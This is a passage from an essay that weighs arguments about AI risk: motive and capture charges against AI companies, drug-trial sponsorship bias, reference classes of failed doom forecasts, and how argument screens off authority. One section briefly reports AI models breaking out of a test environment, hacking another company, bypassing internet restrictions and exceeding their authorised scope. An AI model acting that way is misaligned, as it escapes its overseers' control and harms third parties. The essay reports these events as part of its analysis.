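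Others have inferred motive from interest in general terms. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, asked for "a modicum of skepticism" towards anyone with so much money at stake who wants aggressive regulation. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but that the companies were also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Von Thun's mixed reading seems the most plausible. A company's commercial position does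 not determine its policy, since OpenAI faces the same cheap competitors and still signed the letter.

By late 2026 Sacks had a more specific objection. According to Ya Libnan, he argued that Amodei's latest proposals, which included independent audits, would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that the many small firms that customise models could not. This is a reasonable worry about any rule of this kind, and how serious it is depends on where lawmakers set the exemptions. In August, Amodei had called equating regulation with capture "an overly simplified picture of the world", and said that Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones.

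Parts of the later package do fit that description. It would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, which would give the others time to catch up. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted a cartel would more likely ask for one light federal rule and protection from liability.

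If the companies do capture their regulators anyway, that would be a good reason to oppose the rules, but it would be little evidence about the risk. Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which he thinks the big banks turned to their advantage. He may be right, but the financial crisis that led to the act was still real. Andreessen partly accepted this point. He allowed that the Baptists may be right even when bootleggers exploit them, and said that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

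### The interest in playing the risk down

Critics who argue from money tend to count only the incentives to exaggerate risk, but AI companies also have an incentive to understate it. They make money by releasing models, and they benefit from doing so before their competitors. If a company concludes that its next model is unsafe, it loses a product. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks more acute.

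Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with that sentence and used it against its author. He argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interest cannot be aligned, so somebody else should decide how fast the industry moves. He noted that Amodei was very concerned about the risks and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei because of the money he stands to make, but Sacks thinks it leads him to ask for too much regulation, while Karpf thinks it leads him to do too little about the danger. If Karpf is right, the companies' behaviour is a reason to think the risk is larger.

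A company's combined incentives favour the middle position that AI is dangerous enough to need careful developers but safe enough if this company builds it. Amodei's published view is close to that. In his second essay on the subject, dated 30 November 2026, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi remarked that Amodei has to believe something like this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

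People with no model to sell have reached more pessimistic conclusions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Forecasters who specialise in AI risk have their own reason to sound alarmed, which is the one Andreessen described. One would expect this disagreement whether money influenced both sides or both were sincere.

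### What people gave up in 2026

Warnings take little effort to make, so they are poor evidence of what anyone believes. An act that costs money is better evidence, but only if someone who didn't believe the warnings would have avoided it. Several acts in 2026 may meet this condition.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Kahn recounts that in July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Days later it emerged that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model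 had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

These decisions delayed OpenAI and presumably lost it sales, so they are hard to explain as advertising. But a company with no opinion about human extinction might have made the same decisions. OpenAI's models had broken into somebody else's computers, which exposed it to legal and political trouble, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought it had trouble controlling its current models, but much weaker evidence of what it expects from far more capable ones.

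Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Commercial pressure would lead a company to drop such a promise once it became expensive to keep. Someone who sincerely feared AI might also drop it, believing that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Abandoning a well-known safety promise is poor publicity for a company that supposedly sells itself on safety. It also suggests that outsiders should not give much weight to Amodei's more recent statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

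Amodei's September essay contained mostly statements rather than commitments, and rival executives gave up nothing by agreeing with it. Anthropic did commit to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. thezvi called this an excellent commitment, but judged that companies had since given evaluators less than promised.

The November essay reported a larger sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

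It is hard to check how much this cost. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the commentator's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, and eleven days later the essay presented the delay as responsible conduct. Anthropic had meanwhile released new Claude models in September and November. The share price rose by about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show how investors took the news. The commentator accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay.

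Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made the clearest sacrifice. He resigned in September, warning that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV (2026) reported that he left before he had worked long enough to keep his shares. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Trent relates that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with Coxon and personally estimated the risk at more than 10 percent over the next ten years.

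Coxon had a financial interest in staying and keeping quiet, so his departure is strong evidence that he meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also give up fortunes for false beliefs, and employees who quietly decide that the risk is small don't make the news. Coxon does not seem to have been alone. According to Ya Libnan, Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Many of these employees presumably own shares that would lose value if the companies stopped.

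These acts are evidence against the view that nobody at the companies believes the warnings. They don't rule out the possibility that people have sincerely come to believe what it benefits them to believe. Detecting that would require comparing people who have that incentive with otherwise similar people who don't.

### What the drug trials showed

Medical researchers have made this comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. Lundh and colleagues looked at how often each group of studies reported that the product worked, and how often its conclusions favoured the product.

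Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). So if 50 in every 100 independent studies had such results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The ratio for harms was 1.37, but the estimate was too imprecise to be useful (0.64 to 2.93).

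The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less well with their own results. A sponsor can also get a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by testing only drugs that already look promising, so some of the gap may not be distortion. Readers should therefore discount a sponsored trial somewhat, but not treat it as worthless or as evidence that the drug fails.

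No one can calculate a similar ratio for AI risk. Researchers have run thousands of drug trials on questions similar enough to count together, some of them funded by people with nothing to sell, but nobody can run repeated trials of whether advanced AI escapes human control. One could still compare the probabilities of disaster given by people paid by AI companies, people paid by safety charities, and people paid by neither. But people choose employers partly based on what they already believe, so a difference between the groups would not show that the pay caused it. Those with no stake have often spent little time on the question, and it would be hard to separate the effect of their independence from that of their inexperience.

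### When a bias argument is worth making

Scott Alexander had proposed distrusting one's own sense of conviction, but he was also wary of attributing other people's convictions to bias. In *Caution On Bias Arguments*, a 2019 essay on Slate Star Codex, he pointed out that anyone can name a bias on either side of any issue. People might favour colonising the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike new technology. Each side notices the biases that work against it and overlooks the rest. It is also not clear that the people with the most at stake deserve the least trust. A tobacco executive is a bad judge of whether cigarettes are dangerous, but if a medieval king proposes to expel the Jews from England, a Jew's personal stake is no reason to ignore his objection.

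Alexander thought that a public argument from bias could still be useful if the critic told people something surprising, put a number on the bias, or pointed to a less biased source. His example of a useful surprise was that a drug's maker had run the study that found the drug effective. In medicine, the obvious less biased source is studies that the manufacturer did not pay for.

The charge that AI safety researchers have jobs that depend on the risk does badly by these standards. Everyone knows that they work on AI safety for a living, and nobody has measured how much their livelihood affects their estimates. Readers could rely instead on people outside the field who have studied the question. Alexander thought biases were most worth raising about oneself, which a researcher could do by asking what would happen to their career if they decided the risk was small.

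Accusations of hype are more convincing when they are specific. One informative detail is that Anthropic listed its training delay as a risk to investors before presenting it to the public as caution. The 7 percent rise in its shares is a precise figure, but it doesn't measure bias. Independent testers are a better source on what a model can do than the company selling it, as long as the company gives them proper access, though their tests cannot settle what future models will do.

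The capture charge comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Critics can find out who proposed an exemption, estimate what an audit costs companies of different sizes, and ask legislators to consult people with no financial stake in the outcome. It also has the least bearing on the size of the risk, because it is about whether the proposed rules are fair.

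## The argument from past predictions of disaster

A critic can judge the researchers' warnings by how similar warnings have turned out. For a century, people have predicted that some technology would soon ruin the world, and it hasn't happened. If nearly all such forecasts were wrong, a new one should start with a low probability, whoever makes it and however well they argue. This argument is about the size of the risk and doesn't depend on the researchers' characters, incomes or motives. At its best, it is a real use of reference classes, because it relies on counting past cases.

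### A century of failed forecasts

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, found no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that industrial civilization would end when the coal ran out, but the public took little notice. The fear became widespread only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attack. Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

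After 1945 people attached the fear to particular technologies. At first they expected nuclear war to make the whole planet radioactive, and in the 1980s they expected it to fill the upper atmosphere with soot and cause a worldwide famine. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that overpopulation would bring mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would run out of raw materials and poison the world with its waste. Many people then came to believe that global warming would make the earth uninhabitable, and the latest fear is about AI.

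Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop similarly. Careful thinkers describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some then use looser assumptions to construct a vivid scenario in which it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists repeat the scenario without the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is the step from "possible in principle" to "soon", and that AI forecasters hide that step inside elaborate models. He cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study of when AI might transform the world, which assumed what Cotra called a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was simpler to analyse.

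This is a serious objection to anyone who gives a date, but a less serious one to MIRI, whose case for early research did not depend on AI arriving soon.

The record is also less one-sided than it looks, because some of the forecasts were conditional and remain untested. There has been no nuclear war since the theory of nuclear winter appeared, so the absence of a nuclear winter does not count against the theory. Landau-Taylor has better reasons to doubt it. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. But a critic who relies on these facts about soot is taking the inside view.

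In other cases people acted on the warning. Landau-Taylor writes that wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. As he argues, this is evidence that industrial society can solve its problems. But it also means that a warning can be counted as a failed prediction because people listened to it. The year 2000 computer bug may be another example. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

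Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each forecast's own reasoning on its technical merits. He also thinks people in the 1920s were right that technology's power to destroy grows over time.

### Coffee and the printing press

A cruder version of the argument compares fear of AI with fear of coffee. A widely shared social media thread described early attempts to suppress coffee and predicted that AI would become just as ordinary. *AI #45*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, quotes the prediction that children in ten years' time will "wonder what all the fuss was about".

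Many people associate the comparison with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic about AI risk. The blogger algon33 credits LeCun with making it, but names Daniel Jeffries as the person who argued for it. The attribution to LeCun is therefore second-hand, and there is better evidence that he compares AI with the printing press. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, which nonetheless brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript of a United Nations keynote in which LeCun used the same analogy and spoke of "medieval obscurantism".

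Opponents of printing did say things that now sound silly. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes how the Doge ignored a Venetian named de Strata, who had complained to him that printers were flooding the market with indecent books and that young girls were learning sinfulness from Ovid.

In 2024, Scott Alexander examined the coffee comparison and could not find a version of it that worked. People were wrong to worry about coffee, but they have been right to worry about other things, and the coffee story gives no reason to put AI with the false alarms. He compared it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then noticed that his own side argues in a similar way when it cites Ernest Rutherford's failure to foresee the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows what everybody already knew, that a confident expert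 can be wrong about what is possible.

Others made the same point with different examples. One person quoted in *AI #45* brought up Radithor, a drink containing radium that people once bought for their health. The journalist Matthew Yglesias noted that someone could have written the same thread to mock anyone who worried about crack cocaine or the mass marketing of OxyContin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagined asking a builder whether a new bridge was safe to drive across. A very bad builder would reply that fearing the bridge is like fearing coffee, while a good one would show the design and the calculations.

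Coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Charles II tried to ban coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought people were using them to plot against the crown. The AI researcher Davidad argued that the king was right about the danger, since information spread through coffeehouses helped the Dutch arrange the invasion that removed his brother from the throne in 1688. Davidad may overstate the coffeehouses' role, but LeCun's example of printing has the same problem, because feudal lords were right to fear printing if it helped end feudalism.

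*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 essay by algon33, argues that people who warned of a specific loss were often right about it, and that later generations stopped minding. Machines put textile workers out of work. Writing weakened the habit of memorising long poems, as Socrates had feared, and television and the internet made people worse at reading difficult books. The essay grants that these changes brought benefits the doomsayers missed, and that most of the changes were worth it.

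The cases in the essay are hand-picked too. Someone arguing for the opposite conclusion could cite the people who expected the Rapture in September 2025, or those who said that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children into Satanists. Most of the successful predictions were that a way of life would decline, and a good record on those is little guide to whether a prediction of extinction will come true.

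### Why a hand-picked case proves so little

The story about coffee is what statisticians would call filtered evidence, meaning that somebody chose to present it because it favours a conclusion. Suppose one person thinks that 90 percent of alarms about technology are false, and another thinks that 50 percent are. If they draw one past alarm at random and it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, in favour of the first person's view. Ten random draws that are all false would give a ratio of 1.8^10, or about 357. But someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whichever person is right, so the ratio for that example is 1, and ten more examples found the same way don't favour either view.

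Alexander illustrated this point with the war in Ukraine. If someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory reports that Russia has good tanks, a listener learns only that Russia is ahead on at least one factor out of a hundred, which was already likely. The same report would be slightly stronger evidence if the person had picked the factor at random.

He also considered a more charitable reading, that the coffee story is meant to remind people of all the other panics they know about. For that to work, false alarms would have to outnumber dangers that people ignored until too late. He listed tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda among the ignored dangers, and thought that nobody had properly counted both and that doing so might be impossible in principle.

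Part of the difficulty is deciding what each person predicted. Global warming is on Landau-Taylor's list of apocalypses that failed to arrive and on Alexander's list of dangers that people took too lightly. Both can be right, because Landau-Taylor means the popular belief that the planet will become uninhabitable and Alexander means serious harm. The result depends heavily on whether the person compiling the list uses the careful warning or the lurid one.

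Landau-Taylor's survey is much better than a single anecdote, since he tried to cover every technological apocalypse that became popular in the West. But because it covers only popular predictions, we can't conclude from it how often specialists' lesser-known warnings come true.

### Which class AI belongs to

Even with a complete list of past alarms, we would still have to choose which ones to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a doctor wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man will live to eighty. The doctor can look up the figure for men of fifty, for smokers or for marathon runners. If the patient is all three, the figures will differ, and the doctor must decide which to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Statistical methods can also reduce the problem when someone makes thousands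 of similar predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises on every interpretation of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, agrees and explains why in the case of medicine. A doctor who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which objective facts about the patient should constrain them, which amounts to choosing a reference class. A funder who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1 percent "on the outside view" has likewise chosen a class, even if they never said which.

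Laplace's rule shows how much depends on the choice. It is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before we see any cases, every underlying success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. It avoids the absurd conclusion that something is impossible because it has not happened yet. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has compiled these lists.

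| Class | Cases | Came true | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of human extinction | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| The same, with every street preacher added | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Specialists' warnings about a technology they had studied | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Machines more capable than people | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A sceptic can cut the estimate to about a tenth by adding street preachers to the class, and someone who is worried can raise it to 50 percent by counting only specialists. The two figures also answer slightly different questions. If half of all specialists' warnings came true, half would be right about the harm they described, such as cancer or poisoning, and almost none of them described extinction. The last row has the narrowest class and no cases, so its 50 percent comes entirely from the assumption built into the rule.

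Critics and believers have proposed other reference classes. AI could belong with earlier technologies, most of which people learned to use safely, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the others. MIRI pointed to the economist Robin Hanson's list of four earlier turning points, rare events that transformed the world: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, the invention of agriculture, and industrialization.

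Kokotajlo would call most of these comparisons analogies. His post *Taboo "Outside View"*, which proposed that people stop using the phrase, reserved "reference class" for comparisons with a larger sample and a closer resemblance. It opened with somebody's remark that people can only use outside-view considerations to understand AI takeoff because no one has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases to count.

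Some readers of the post did not accept his remedy. One reviewer wrote that people misuse the word "truth" as well, and that asking speakers to be more specific would be enough. Another kept using the phrase for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms, but agreed that applying it to Hanson's turning points overstated the strength of that reasoning. Kokotajlo called the moderate version sensible but stood by his own. His distinction weakens the argument from failed forecasts whatever people decide about the phrase. Landau-Taylor's cases include a war, a famine, a shortage of metals and a change in the climate. They are alike in that people feared them, but their causes are quite different.

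### Forecasts that nobody could live to confirm

Forecasts of extinction are also an unusual reference class, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Anyone who counts past forecasts will find only failures, whether the danger was small or large. At most one such forecast can ever be right, so the record would contain only failures even if extinction were about to happen.

How much this matters is disputed. Suppose that each of 50 past forecasts had an independent 10 percent chance of coming true. The probability that humanity would survive them all would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, the probability would be about 60 percent. Survival is therefore about 117 times as likely on the lower estimate, which looks like excellent evidence that such forecasts are rarely right. The objection is that anyone counting the forecasts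 could not have observed a different outcome. Given that somebody is there to count, a record of 0 out of 50 is certain on either estimate, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but most people would say he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival seems to be some evidence that past dangers were small. This evidence is weaker than the ratio of 117 suggests, because that calculation treats the 50 forecasts as independent and equally serious, and many of them came from people with no knowledge of any danger.

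The effect also gives defenders of AI warnings only a limited reply, because most of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list would have left survivors. If mass starvation had ended industrial society in the 1970s, people today would know about it. The failure of those forecasts is therefore ordinary evidence that popular predictions of collapse tend to be exaggerated.

### The trouble with first occurrences

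MIRI objected to the whole approach because it rules out anything new. Many people have believed that they could fly, and most of them were deluded or died trying. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that history would have lost money, while someone who looked at the physics and engineering might have been right. Similarly, if Norman Borlaug had claimed that he would save a billion lives, the historical record would have counted as much against him as against any boaster.

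The critic can answer that most people who claim to be the first are wrong. Somebody who bet against every inventor of a flying machine in the nineteenth century would have lost very few bets and ended up much richer than somebody who backed them all. Betting this way means missing the Wright brothers in order to be right about the rest. This is correct as a point about probability, and MIRI did not deny it.

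MIRI replied that people can "predictably miss every 'first'" without much harm when experiments are cheap, but that this becomes a fatal flaw when they are not. A person who wrongly doubted the Wright brothers could read about the flight in the newspaper and change their mind, but nobody could do that after ignoring a correct warning of extinction. This lowers the probability at which precautions become worthwhile, though it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true. At a probability of 1.9 percent, a precaution sure to prevent the disaster would be worth up to about one fifty-second of the loss. Real precautions are less reliable, so they are worth correspondingly less.

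A bettor could also have done better than backing or rejecting every inventor. By the end of 1902 the Wright brothers had measured the lift of many wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of controlled glides, which hardly any of their predecessors had done. The history of failed flying machines was the right starting point for judging the Wrights' chances, but anyone who knew about this work had good reason to rate those chances higher.

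The same calculation works for AI. Someone who accepts the illustrative 1.9 percent starts with odds of 1 to 51. Three independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to about 56 percent. If the evidence consists of three versions of one argument, or if listeners would find it convincing whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should hardly move. Landau-Taylor sets a similar standard in Palladium, where he tells readers not to believe the latest prophecy without a complete argument that leaves no critical step vague. A low starting probability is a reason to demand such an argument, but someone who then refuses to examine it is no longer relying on the record of past forecasts.

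## The reply that a good argument stands apart from whoever makes it

MIRI defended the field by imagining two people who both look vaguely like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a hundred years but can't give a good reason. The other expects people to build AGI within a hundred years and can give a good reason. MIRI wrote that a listener who has heard them both need not put much weight on how either of them looked at first, because "argument screens off evidence from authority". Screening off means that once we know one fact, a second no longer matters to a claim, because it bore on the claim only through the first. MIRI took the phrase from an essay on probability by Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the idea is older.

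### Explaining an error before finding one

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name Bulverism for the habit of explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that nobody needs to refute an argument if they can assume it is wrong and explain the mistake.

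Lewis also imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had a large balance at the bank. Somebody who suspects him of wishful thinking has to check the arithmetic, because studying his psychology can't show whether the balance is right. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic turns out to be wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

Anyone can dismiss an argument this way, which is why Lewis thought it discredited reasoning in general. A comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his explanation that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes. A critic who attributes the fear of AI to neuroticism without answering the case for it is doing this, and so is a safety researcher who attributes Cegłowski's doubts to his dislike of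 alarmists.

Logicians call the more general mistake of judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy. According to Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s and at first meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. Textbooks still disagree about whether the fallacy includes accepting a belief because of its origin or only rejecting one. Klement gives an example of each. If a politician takes a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise, it would be a mistake to infer that the position is wrong. If the same position had cost her campaign money, people might applaud her courage, but it would be just as mistaken to infer that she was right. People might likewise applaud Jacob Coxon for giving up his shares in Anthropic when he resigned,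 but it would be a mistake to infer from this that he is right.

But judging a belief by its origin is often sensible. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that people trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because they know how its program searches for moves, although they can't check the search themselves. He contrasted this with the ring structure of benzene, which the chemist August Kekulé first saw in a dream. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have since established the structure so firmly that its origin no longer matters.

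*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) applies the same condition to religion. If people had incontrovertible direct evidence for God, the psychological origins of their belief would be irrelevant. The essay holds that they have no such evidence, so the origins matter.

The case for AI risk has less support than the structure of benzene, which experiments have confirmed, but more than a bare assertion. No experiment has established that advanced AI would escape human control and destroy humanity, though there are arguments to examine. The more those arguments establish on their own, the less the facts about researchers matter.

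### How one fact can make another irrelevant

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) opens with a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90 percent likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising claim, and Arthur thinks it 10 percent likely. Arthur then hears two claims about physics from people whose credentials he doesn't know. David gives a detailed argument with references, and Arthur thinks his claim 90 percent likely. Ernie's argument contains several unsupported steps, and Arthur thinks his claim 10 percent likely.

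Authority and argument have seemed equally powerful so far, but they differ once Arthur knows both. Suppose Barry and Charles now present equally good full technical cases, and David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. If Arthur can follow the technical arguments, Barry's credentials should now give him at most a minor advantage over Charles. David should still have a large advantage over Ernie, because his argument remains good evidence after Arthur learns that their credentials match.

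Yudkowsky explained the difference with the example of a garden sprinkler. It runs for ten minutes at a time, and the pavement is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it stops. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement therefore has a 90 percent chance of being slippery. At night the sprinkler is on 10 percent of the time, so somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9 percent (10 percent of 90 percent).

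Someone who knows both facts might be tempted to average the two figures, but the right answer is 90 percent. Night affects the pavement only by affecting whether the sprinkler is on. If we already know that it is on, the time of day adds nothing. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler) = 90%

Expert opinion has the same structure, at least in an idealised case. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe claims that have good arguments:

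truth → argument → expert belief

A person who knows only that an expert believes something can reason backwards along the chain, first to the probable existence of a good argument and then to the probable truth of the claim. For someone who already has the argument, the expert's belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows why. It gives:

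P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument) × P(expert | truth, argument) / P(expert | argument)

In this chain, the truth can influence the expert only through the argument. Once we know the argument, the expert is equally likely to believe the claim whether it is true or false. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore equal, so it cancels to 1.

The result is easier to see with an invented example in which 100 of 2,000 surprising claims are true. Strong arguments exist for 80 of the true claims and 190 of the 1,900 false ones. A careful expert endorses 90 percent of the claims that have strong arguments and 20 percent of the rest, which comes to 76 true claims and 513 false ones. Someone who knows only that the expert endorses a claim should give it a probability of 76/589, or 12.9 percent. Someone who has examined the argument and knows it is strong should give it 80/270,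 or 29.6 percent. If this second person then learns that the expert agrees, the possibilities narrow to 72 true claims and 171 false ones, and the probability is 72/243, which is still 29.6 percent.

### Where bias enters

One commenter asked Yudkowsky where he got such strong claims about how science works. He replied that they were an obvious first approximation, mainly to how people ought to weigh evidence. He then added two more influences on what experts believe:

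truth → argument → expert belief ← noise, bias

Noise means the unpredictable bad influences on what an expert believes, and bias means the predictable ones. Neither affects whether the expert's claim is true. Showing that the people who fear AI are vain doesn't make AI safe, just as giving a physics theory's supporters more authority doesn't make the theory true.

This reply assumes that the people in question have no power over the danger. If the developers of AI are reckless, their recklessness makes AI more dangerous, which is a reason to worry more. The diagram then needs an arrow from their character to the truth of the claim.

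Yudkowsky used two dice to illustrate why bias still matters to a listener who hasn't examined the argument. If you learn that the first die shows a six, you know nothing new about the second. If you also learn that the two add up to seven, the second must show a one. An expert's belief is like the total, since a good argument, a bias or both could produce it. When a listener discovers a strong bias, a good argument is less needed to explain the belief, and so less likely to exist.

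Suppose the expert in the invented example is so biased that they endorse 90 percent of all claims, whatever the arguments. They now endorse 90 true claims and 1,710 false ones, so a claim has the same 5 percent chance of being true after they endorse it as before.

| What the listener knows | If the expert is careful | If the expert is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the argument nor the expert's view | 5% | 5% |
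| The expert endorses the claim | 12.9% | 5% |
| The argument is strong | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| The argument is strong and the expert endorses the claim | 29.6% | 29.6% |

If someone believes a claim only because an expert said it, learning that the expert is biased removes their reason to believe it. It makes no difference to someone who knows that the argument for the claim is strong. So a critic who proves that safety researchers are anxious, or that their jobs depend on the risk, has answered people who believe in the risk because the researchers do, but not yet those who believe in it because they have checked Bostrom's premises.

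Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can eliminate authority, because good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He thought people should have slightly more confidence in a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, an eminent theorist, than in the same statement from Yudkowsky himself. But "because algebra trumps authority", he had also found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

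Few steps in the case for AI risk are as easy to check as algebra, so facts about the researchers are more relevant than they would be if the researchers had a proof. Those facts matter even more to readers who can't judge the argument, or who see only the arguments that somebody has selected for them.

### What remains after a successful debunking

Suppose a listener has heard no arguments and has only a witness's word. The listener starts with a 5 percent probability that a certain danger is real. The witness warns of such a danger 80 percent of the time when it is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, 50 dangers are real and the witness warns of 40 of them. The other 950 are imaginary and the witness warns of 190. Of the 230 warnings, 40 are correct, so a warning raises the probability to 17.4 percent.

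Now suppose a critic shows that the witness would warn 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. The witness then warns of 45 real dangers and 855 imaginary ones, so only 5 percent of the 900 warnings are correct. This is the same as the prior, because a warning that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1.

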